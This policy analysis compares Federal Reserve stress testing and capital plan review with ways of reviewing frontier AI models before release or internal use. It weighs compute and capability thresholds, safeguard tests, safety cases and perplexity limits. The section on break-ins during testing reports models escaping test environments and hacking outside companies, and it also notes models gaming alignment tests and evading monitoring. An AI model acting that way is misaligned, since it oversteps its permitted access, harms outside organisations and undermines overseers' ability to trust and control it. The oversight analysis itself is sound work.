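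The Federal Reserve excused certain firms with $100 billion to $250 billion of assets from filing a capital plan in 2019. It also stopped objecting to capital plans on qualitative grounds for all but five firms, the US arms of Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, TD and UBS, according to its *Requirements in CCAR 2019*.

The Federal Reserve based the 2017 exemption on evidence, explaining in the Federal Register that most of the firms it released were meeting its expectations for capital planning or were close to meeting them. But a size threshold also exempts any bank that later grows into the same range, whether or not it has a similar record. Total assets are easy to check, but they are a weak indicator of how well a bank's managers understand its risks.

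### What counts as a change to an AI model

An AI reviewer would need to decide which developers to cover and which of their changes to examine. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can help with the first decision but is a poor guide to the second. A developer can estimate it before training ends, and an outsider can check it against the hardware and time used.

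A developer can make a model more dangerous in at least six ways:

- It can train a new base model, the general model from which it makes its products.
- It can train an existing model further, for example on programming tasks.
- It can give the model new tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code.
- It can loosen the safeguards that block harmful requests.
- It can open the model to more users.
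- It can publish the weights, which lets users remove the safeguards.

Only the first two involve training the model further. Counting training operations would not have revealed the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the export controls in June.

Even when a developer trains a model further, the total amount of training is a crude measure of whether the release needs sign-off. Short training on a narrow skill can matter more than long training on general text. Developers also find more efficient methods, so a new model below a fixed training threshold can match older models above it.

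The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, covers models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model earns rewards for good results). Because the count is cumulative, every later version of a model above the threshold is also above it, however small the change.

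The bill adds heavier duties for developers that meet two financial thresholds over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer that spent billions on a model but sold almost nothing would escape the heavier duties, unless affiliated companies brought in enough revenue. Such a developer might be using a very capable model only internally.

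Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a developer that makes a "substantial modification" to a model must publish a report by the time it deploys the modified model, but it does not have to wait for an answer. A substantial modification is a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, where the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature.

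That definition is nearly circular, because a developer must know whether a change calls for a risk assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write firmer criteria. The bill's examples omit weaker safeguards, which would be an obvious addition.

The under secretary could also raise the compute and financial thresholds but could not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to consider more efficient algorithms when setting the compute threshold, but greater efficiency is a reason to lower it, since developers then need less compute to build an equally dangerous model.

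### Break-ins during testing and the limits of release review

A veto over releases protects the public only if the danger begins when outsiders get access. In 2026, four leading developers disclosed or confirmed that models they were still training or testing had entered other organisations' systems.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models were told they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

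Meta confirmed a similar break-in, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, according to the Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In December, Reuters reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had also left test environments and hacked outside systems.

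In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A review only at release would have come too late to prevent a break-in by an unreleased model, and would have ended before any new test of a model already on sale. It would also not cover internal use before release, and a developer's staff can use a model for months before offering it to customers, or never offer it at all. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when METR's testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

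Moving the review to the start of training would not work well because there would be no finished model to examine. A review before internal use would give the reviewer something to test, but the tests can cause harm. Developers also produce far more intermediate versions during training than any outside body could approve one by one.

EU bank supervisors partly solve this problem by approving a model's methods, controls and computer systems, so a bank can run new loans through an approved model without applying again. A reviewer of AI models could similarly approve a developer's arrangements for containing and monitoring its models, then let the developer train and test freely within them. The developer would need new permission to weaken those arrangements, for example by connecting a test to the live internet.

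Approval on paper would probably not have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration, so the reviewer would also have to require a check of the actual connections before each risky test. OpenAI has adopted some similar controls. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. It also requires an internal review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Sign-off before internal use therefore looks feasible, although OpenAI is reviewing itself.

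The *FRONTIER Act* would require very large developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess the risks of internal use as well as release. These organisations would report at least every six months, so a developer could train a model and put it to wide internal use between reports.

### Whether EU law exempts testing

The European Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Developers could hardly do research if they had to meet every duty of the Act during early experiments.

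Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The models did enter real companies' systems, but the Act describes real-world testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' "development" as well as from their sale and use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also does not protect a developer testing a model already on the market. No court has settled the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

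### Five model changes sorted into three classes

The table below is illustrative and does not come from any law or proposal. It applies the three EU classes to a developer that already has permission to sell access to one model with stated tools and safeguards.

| Change | More training of the model | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new base model | Yes | Permission | Nobody has reviewed its abilities |
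| The developer publishes the approved model's weights | No | Permission | It cannot undo the release |
| The developer lets the model run code on outside computers | No | Notice before | The model can now act on what it knows |
| The developer relaxes a filter that blocks too many harmless requests | No | Notice before | Some harmful requests may also get through |
| The developer tightens a filter after finding a way round it | No | Report afterwards | Waiting would leave the fault open |

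A threshold based on extra training would catch only the new base model. The ability to run code is the hardest change to classify, because it may add little to a weak model but could let a strong one carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. The reviewer would therefore need to be able to move a change into the permission class during the notice period, as EU bank supervisors can.

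Under this scheme, the requirements for changing a filter depend on whether the change tightens or loosens it. Anthropic could have installed its stricter filter for Fable 5 immediately and told the reviewer afterwards. But the company would have had to give notice and wait before later relaxing the filter so that it blocked fewer harmless requests from programmers.

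## Setting a standard that a reviewer can test

A reviewer with a veto needs a standard it can apply to every firm, and firms need to know how to meet that standard. The Federal Reserve applied two standards in its yearly review of capital plans, one to a bank's capital under stress and one to the quality of its planning.

### Capital after an imagined recession

The Federal Reserve (2019) described the calculation in its instructions to banks for that year's review. It first published economic scenarios, the harshest of which was a severe recession, and applied the same ones to every bank. Banks with large trading businesses also had to assume a sudden market shock. Some had to assume the default of the trading partner whose failure would cost them most. The test covered nine quarters, from January 2019 to March 2021.

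Each bank filed detailed data on its business as it stood at the end of 2018. The Federal Reserve ran its own models on these data to project the bank's losses, revenue and assets in each quarter. If a bank's records on a group of loans were too poor to model, the Federal Reserve could assign those loans a loss rate as high as the 90th percentile of its estimates for other banks, so a bank could not count on gaining by leaving data out.

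The Federal Reserve then subtracted the dividends and buybacks that the bank had planned for normal times, assuming that the bank would not cut them in the recession. Finally, it compared the bank's lowest ratio in any of the nine quarters with the legal minimum, which was 4.5% for common equity, the strongest form of capital. If the bank issues no new stock, it passes when:

lowest value of (starting capital − losses so far − payouts so far) ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 4.5%

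Losses here are net of revenue. The bank also had to stay above the minimums for up to four other capital ratios and pass tests it ran itself, which usually gave milder results.

Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, which stay constant. By the worst quarter, the recession has cost the bank $50 billion, which lowers its capital ratio by 5 percentage points. The table compares two payout plans.

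| | Original plan | Reduced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting ratio | 12% | 12% |
| Losses by the worst quarter | 5 points | 5 points |
| Payouts by the worst quarter | 3.2 points ($32 billion) | 2 points ($20 billion) |
| Lowest ratio | 3.8% | 5% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Before deciding, the Federal Reserve showed each bank its results and let it reduce its planned payouts once. This bank could work out that $25 billion was the most it could pay by the worst quarter, so it would know how far to cut.

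The result was less precise than the arithmetic made it look. GAO's *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) found that the Federal Reserve had not analysed how uncertainty in its separate models affected the final ratios, so nobody could say how likely a bank with a projected 3.8% was to end up above 4.5%. GAO also criticised the reliance on a single severe scenario, since a bank that survives one kind of crisis may be badly exposed to another.

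### Why a bank with ample capital could fail

For the second standard, supervisors assessed how the bank had arrived at its plan. GAO lists seven principles that they used:

1. **Risk management:** the bank can identify, measure and control all its important risks.
2. **Loss estimates:** it can turn those measurements into estimated losses under a range of scenarios and add them up across the firm.
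3. **Resource estimates:** it can estimate the capital and revenue it would have under the same scenarios.
4. **Effect on capital:** it combines the two estimates and compares the result with its own goals.
5. **Capital policy:** it has sound methods for setting those goals, deciding on payouts and preparing for a shortfall.
6. **Internal controls:** it documents its work, and independent staff check its models.
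7. **Governance:** its directors and senior managers oversee the process and regularly review its weaknesses.

Teams of supervisors proposed a rating from one to four for each principle and recorded whether the bank was improving. By 2019 the Federal Reserve had regrouped the principles into six areas.

The ratings informed the decision, but the Federal Reserve needed legal grounds to object. The Federal Register notice sets out three, apart from a shortage of capital:

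- The bank had serious supervisory problems that it had not resolved, whether or not they concerned capital.
- The assumptions and analysis behind its plan, or its methods for reviewing its own planning, were not reasonable or appropriate.
- Its planning or its proposed payouts were unsafe or unsound, or would break a law, an order or an agreement with the Federal Reserve.

The 2019 instructions made these grounds more concrete. An unresolved problem could justify an objection if it was severe, affected much of the firm, or had stayed open for at least one review cycle with little progress on its causes. Banks that received an objection generally had one critical fault in an important area or significant faults in several areas.

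A bank could have plenty of capital and still fail the Federal Reserve's review, because the capital test depended on the bank's own records. If a bank did not know that two of its divisions had lent to the same struggling company, its filings could understate the danger, and the Federal Reserve's models would start from the wrong figures. When the Federal Reserve proposed dropping the qualitative objection, one commenter defended it, saying it helped keep the data accurate.

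Banks were less certain what would pass when the Federal Reserve judged their planning than when it applied the minimum ratios, which were public. GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not disclosed enough about its qualitative method for outsiders to understand it clearly. The Federal Reserve had also not published examples of leading practice since 2014, although banks had to meet its expectations every year.

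### What a capital ratio for AI would have to do

The capital ratio is useful because everything in the calculation is measured in money. Supervisors can subtract a bank's mortgage losses, trading losses and dividends from its capital and compare what is left with a minimum. The ratio also depends directly on the decision under review, so a bank that fails can pass by paying out less.

An equivalent for AI would combine how much harm a model could do, how well its safeguards work and how widely the developer plans to release it. A developer that failed could then limit access or remove a tool until the result was acceptable. No existing measure combines all three, but several cover part of this.

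### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions or stop. Evaluators usually measure ability by giving models tasks. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, then finds the length of task a model can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results.

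At that rate, the length grows eightfold in a year. A test whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as today's best model can complete will be too easy to measure the best models in about a year. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

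A single score can also hide large differences between skills. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, but the same update reported continued rapid gains on tasks that a computer can check. A threshold based only on programming tests could therefore overstate a model's ability to direct research.

Other thresholds concern a model's effects on the world. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, has one for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own work, as opposed to more computing power, is a plausible cause.

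Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, concluded from the public evidence that the company had already crossed it. There is no agreed way to calculate the factor of two, although it looks as exact as a 4.5% minimum.

Outsiders can attempt such a calculation only with deep access to the developer. METR had that access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish the share of its research that AI performs and plans to give outside evaluators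 access similar to that of its own risk staff.

Capability thresholds don't account for safeguards. A strong model available only to a few vetted users through a monitored service may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose weights anyone can download. Thresholds are therefore better for deciding which models need review than which ones pass.

### Tests of safeguards

A safeguard test measures how often a developer's protections stop people who try to get around them. The developer can run the test itself or allow outside testers to attack the model. The result is a percentage, which makes it seem easy to set a pass mark.

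Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If an attacker had a 1% chance of success on each try, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real tries are not independent, since a filter that catches a request once will probably catch close copies of it. But the example shows why a reviewer would need to set the number of tries as well as the success rate.

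A reviewer could use common scenarios, as the Federal Reserve does. It could give the same team of attackers the same hours and tools to test each developer's model, with the safeguards and access planned for release. In a second test, the reviewer would have to count how many harmless requests the safeguards block, as China's rules already require.

These tests provide little evidence about attacks the testers did not think of. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards despite long testing before its launch. The tests also lose most of their relevance once a developer publishes a model's weights.

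### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot plan a serious cyberattack unaided, that a filter would block most requests for help with one, and that staff would detect and suspend any user who got past the filter. The reviewer can examine the evidence for each claim and check whether the claims depend on a shared assumption, for example that nobody can steal the weights.

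A safety case is the developer's argument for a particular release, so it can cover the model's abilities, safeguards and users together. But it gives a reviewer no figure to compare across developers, and its quality depends on what the developer chose to include. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit based on a concrete metric.

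The bank equivalent is the qualitative review of a capital plan. The bank also made its own argument, and supervisors looked for unreasonable assumptions and missing risks. Examiners who worked on the bank all year could also compare the argument with what they had seen.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), made the proposal closest in form to a capital ratio. He suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

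Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, then:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

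Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Such limits would apply to training, so they could cover models that a developer uses only internally. They would also cover a strong model trained with little computing power, which a compute threshold would miss.

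An outsider would need the model as it stood after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The outsider would also need test text that the model had never seen, for which OpenAI used its own private code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores also vary with a developer's training data and with how its software splits text into pieces, which makes them hard to compare between companies. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

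Deciding where to put the limit would be harder. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change of pace may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

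### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

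Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's figures support him. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. A limit on loss would have detected very little of that progress.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Unlike a bank, which gains by looking stronger than it is, a developer under this limit would gain by making its model look weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be very capable. Technical auditors who read the training code would catch that trick, but they might disagree on whether a subtler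 change, such as a new training objective, counted as cheating.

Finally, a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

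Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and his co-authors would support even a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify one. Larsen and his co-authors see the omission of training after pretraining as a reason to add further limits, though they also think a developer may already be able to build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models through later training alone.

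### Whether the bank comparison survives the lack of data

Bank supervisors have decades of data on loan losses, so they can test a mortgage model on an earlier recession and see whether the predicted share of borrowers defaulted. AI reviewers have the break-ins of 2026 and other incidents, but few recorded catastrophes from which to estimate how likely a worse one is. They also have no common unit for capabilities and safeguards, so they can't subtract a filter's 99% success rate from a capability score of 149 to calculate the remaining risk.

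Bank stress tests also began with poor information, and their history suggests that a reviewer can make useful decisions with a rough test. Federal Reserve staff told GAO that the crisis had exposed large gaps in banks' data on their own risks, yet the 2009 test identified banks that needed more capital. Seven years later, the Federal Reserve was blocking payouts based on models whose combined uncertainty it had not measured.

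This precedent is only partly useful to AI reviewers. The 2009 estimates were rough, but they were in dollars, so supervisors could later compare them with actual losses and improve their models. But if an AI test measures the wrong ability, reviewers may go years without a catastrophe and not discover the mistake.

The qualitative review is a better precedent because it let supervisors judge a bank's planning without reducing it to one number. Several banks told GAO that their divisions used to assess risks separately, and that the stress test requirements led them to assess risks across the whole firm. The banks also complained to GAO about the cost, so they were not just trying to please their supervisor.

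An AI reviewer could judge a developer's risk management in the same way, by checking whether the developer knows which of its test systems have internet access, whether staff outside the product team attack the safeguards, and whether the developer has fixed the faults found in its last review. METR established without a capability score that OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring.

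But the Federal Reserve always had a capital ratio to use alongside its qualitative judgments, and it phased out the qualitative objection first, partly because banks' planning had improved. Commenters had also argued that qualitative judgments belonged in ordinary supervision, where they would not lead to an unexpected public objection that could unsettle markets. A reviewer of AI models would have to rely most on qualitative judgment, the standard that banks found hardest to predict.

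The reviewer could make its decisions more predictable by publishing several minimum results and requiring a developer to meet all of them, as banks had to with their capital ratios. The minimums might cover resistance to a fixed set of attacks and the share of training runs under monitoring. The reviewer could also adopt the Federal Reserve's treatment of missing data. If a developer did not let the reviewer test a safeguard, the reviewer would assume that the safeguard performed about as badly as the worst one it had tested elsewhere.

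## What firms must submit and what the review costs

To apply its two standards, the Federal Reserve needed a large file from each bank and several teams to read it. Figures are available for much of what the filing cost banks, but those for the supervisors' costs are rougher.

### What a bank files

A bank files supporting papers with its capital plan so that supervisors can check the reasoning behind it. The bank documents the models it used to estimate losses, and staff who did not build those models report on whether they work. Board minutes show whether directors questioned the plan before approving it.

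The bank also submits data through a set of forms called the FR Y-14. According to the Federal Reserve, the yearly form contains the bank's projections of its income, losses and capital under each scenario, and a description of its methods. A quarterly form covers its assets, capital and revenue, and a monthly form gives details of its loans.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Federal Reserve estimates that 35 holding companies, each with at least $100 billion in assets, spend 774,828 hours a year on the forms. That is about 22,100 hours per company, or the work of eleven full-time employees. The estimate covers only the forms, so it leaves out most of the work of building and checking models.

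Standard forms let supervisors compare banks, but they are slow to change. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve proposed to collect more detail on banks' loans to financial firms that take no deposits, starting that September. Banks asked for more time, and the Fed adopted the changes only in May 2026, most of them starting with data as of 31 December that year. It also dropped an extra yearly report on trading partners after a commenter pointed out that the figures would barely differ from those in an existing report. If an AI reviewer took two and a half years to change its forms, its questions would be about long-outdated models.

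### What the review cost banks, and what they gained

For its 2016 report, GAO interviewed 19 banking companies, 13 of them subject to CCAR. It picked them for variety, not at random. None had tracked the cost of stress testing separately, and only about half offered estimates.

Six CCAR firms estimated their yearly costs. The lowest estimate was $4 million to $7 million, the highest was more than $90 million, and half fell between $15 million and $30 million. Other firms reported staff numbers. One had about 100 people on the work, while another had about 500 employees with part-time responsibility for it and more than 2,000 others who helped some of the time. Nobody recorded how much time they spent, so these numbers cannot be converted into full-time jobs. More than a third of the companies hired consultants, often for a large part of the work. One firm used them for modelling and technical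 writing.

The costs were small relative to the banks' assets. Every CCAR firm had at least $50 billion of assets, so the $7 million that one firm reported was at most 0.014% of its assets. But most firms said their costs had risen each year or would keep rising, and several blamed the Federal Reserve's growing expectations in the qualitative review. Some also held extra capital because they could not see the Federal Reserve's models.

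Federal Reserve staff replied that costs would level off once banks had built the systems, and that ordinary supervision would have required those systems anyway. GAO's interviews cannot show how much of the spending the review caused, because no bank knew what it would have spent without the review.

The same firms reported benefits beyond gaining a firm-wide view of risk, which several had lacked. For the first time, one quantified how much risk it was willing to take. Others reported better data and more director involvement in capital decisions. One CCAR firm said the tests had improved its pricing.

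Firms that compared the parts of the exercise generally found their own stress tests more useful than the Federal Reserve's. This suggests that much of the benefit came from doing the analysis and having to defend it. That would be a reason to make AI developers write their own safety cases, even if the reviewer also runs tests. But the firms did not put a total value on the benefits, so we can't tell whether they exceeded the costs.

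### The teams that read the file

GAO describes two kinds of team. An on-site team from the regional Reserve Bank that oversaw the firm judged matters such as its risk management, internal controls and governance. Specialist teams each took one subject, such as losses on consumer loans, and compared it across firms. A specialist who has seen thirty banks estimate the same kind of loss can spot an unusual assumption that an examiner who knows only one bank might miss.

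Another team checked whether the on-site teams' judgments were reasonable, consistent and complete. This gave some protection against examiners who had grown used to their bank's habits. All the teams recorded their findings on standard templates, and staff took annual training.

A committee of senior staff settled disagreements and compared results across firms. Its conclusions went through more layers of management to the director of supervision, and then to the Board of Governors, which runs the Federal Reserve. The teams reviewed every key part of capital planning at the largest banks each year, but only selected parts at the others to save effort.

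More than 150 people worked on the 2009 stress test of 19 firms, or about eight per firm, which gives a rough idea of the staff involved. The Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington had about 500 authorised posts in 2025, but that total includes people with other duties and leaves out the examiners at the regional Reserve Banks.

The division is now shrinking. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, told staff that she aimed to cut it to about 350 people by the end of 2026, mainly through departures and voluntary severance, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive. She had argued that bank regulation imposed "unnecessary and significant costs", according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In July 2026 she merged the stress testing group with policy research. In October she announced that supervision would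 be split into five regions, according to Berry's *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026).

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, said the cuts would make supervisors slower to act, and that building up their capacity had taken nearly a decade, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). In a letter to Bowman posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, critics called the staff cuts and new limits on examiners' tools part of "a toxic mix". It is too early to know whether banks have become riskier as a result. But officials can weaken a review by cutting staff and limiting examiners' tools, without repealing the rule behind it.

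### What an AI developer hands over

Frontier developers already produce rough equivalents of most items in a bank's file.

| What the reviewer needs | Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's argument | Capital plan | Safety case or risk report |
| Account of its tests | Model documentation | System card, which describes a model's abilities and test results |
| A second opinion | Validation report | Review by other staff or an outside group |
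| Raw records | Loan data on standard forms | Transcripts and training records, by agreement |
| Direct testing | The supervisor runs its own models on the bank's data | The reviewer tests the AI model itself |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed. Its 186 pages cover chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). It also discusses unreleased models, which a system card written for a release may leave out.

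The misalignment section works as a safety case. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

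Banks must fill in the same forms as their competitors, whereas Anthropic chose its own claims and the evidence for them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against using the words "verifying" and "auditing" when companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game the test.

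As a partial remedy, METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Requiring every developer to answer such a checklist would be a first step towards a standard form, though a reviewer would still need a way to check the answers.

### METR's reviews of the August risk report

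METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report with very different levels of access. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight" (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

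Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their assessment resembles a Federal Reserve finding that a bank has enough capital for now but a weak planning process.

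The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public report would have overrated a safeguard that will matter more as models improve.

METR had the private report and extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

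The public report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold.

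This review came from METR's wider assessment of Anthropic, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Better access let METR check the company's number, but its own estimate was still imprecise.

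A reviewer without a veto can still get a developer to change its filing. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the risk report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The revision would improve the written argument, but not necessarily the safeguards.

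### What someone on site can learn

A firm's file contains only what the firm chose to write down, but an examiner working on site can find out which staff disagreed with the final version, whether managers use the figures they filed, and whether a documented control operates in practice. There is little direct evidence on the value of resident bank examiners. The closest is research that used a bank's distance from its supervisor's office to measure the effect of closer supervision.

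One of the break-ins by Anthropic's models shows why access to raw records matters. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, according to its September account. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, which a reviewer relying on the July disclosure would not have known about. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic found it because it was preparing to show the records to an outsider.

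Regular access also changes what a review can cover. In its June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that a broad study with deep access let it bound risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It considered periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising for addressing misalignment than reviews of a single model at release. METR was writing for its donors and has an interest in wider access, but the break-ins during testing support its point.

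Since 15 October, six METR staff have had desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and nearly the same access as its risk team. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis. This is the closest AI equivalent of a resident bank examination team, although METR is there by agreement, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to the records.

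### How many people an AI reviewer would need

The estimate below assumes that a reviewer organised like the Federal Reserve's teams oversees five developers. Each developer has a resident team, which in the middle case is the same size as METR's team at Anthropic. Four specialist teams compare all five developers on cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, misalignment, and the security of models and test systems. Each major release adds 30 person-weeks of work, slightly more than METR's eleven-week assessment required. A person works 46 weeks a year, and managers, lawyers and security staff add 30%.

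| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents per developer | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Members per specialist team | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Major releases per developer each year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All residents | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| All specialists | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Release reviewers | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| Managers, lawyers and security staff | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| **Total staff** | **44** | **87** | **164** |

The total depends more on the resident and specialist teams than on the releases. Doubling the work per release would raise the middle estimate only from 87 to about 104. The estimate would rise much further if the reviewer also had to approve every change to tools or safeguards, or cover dozens of smaller developers.

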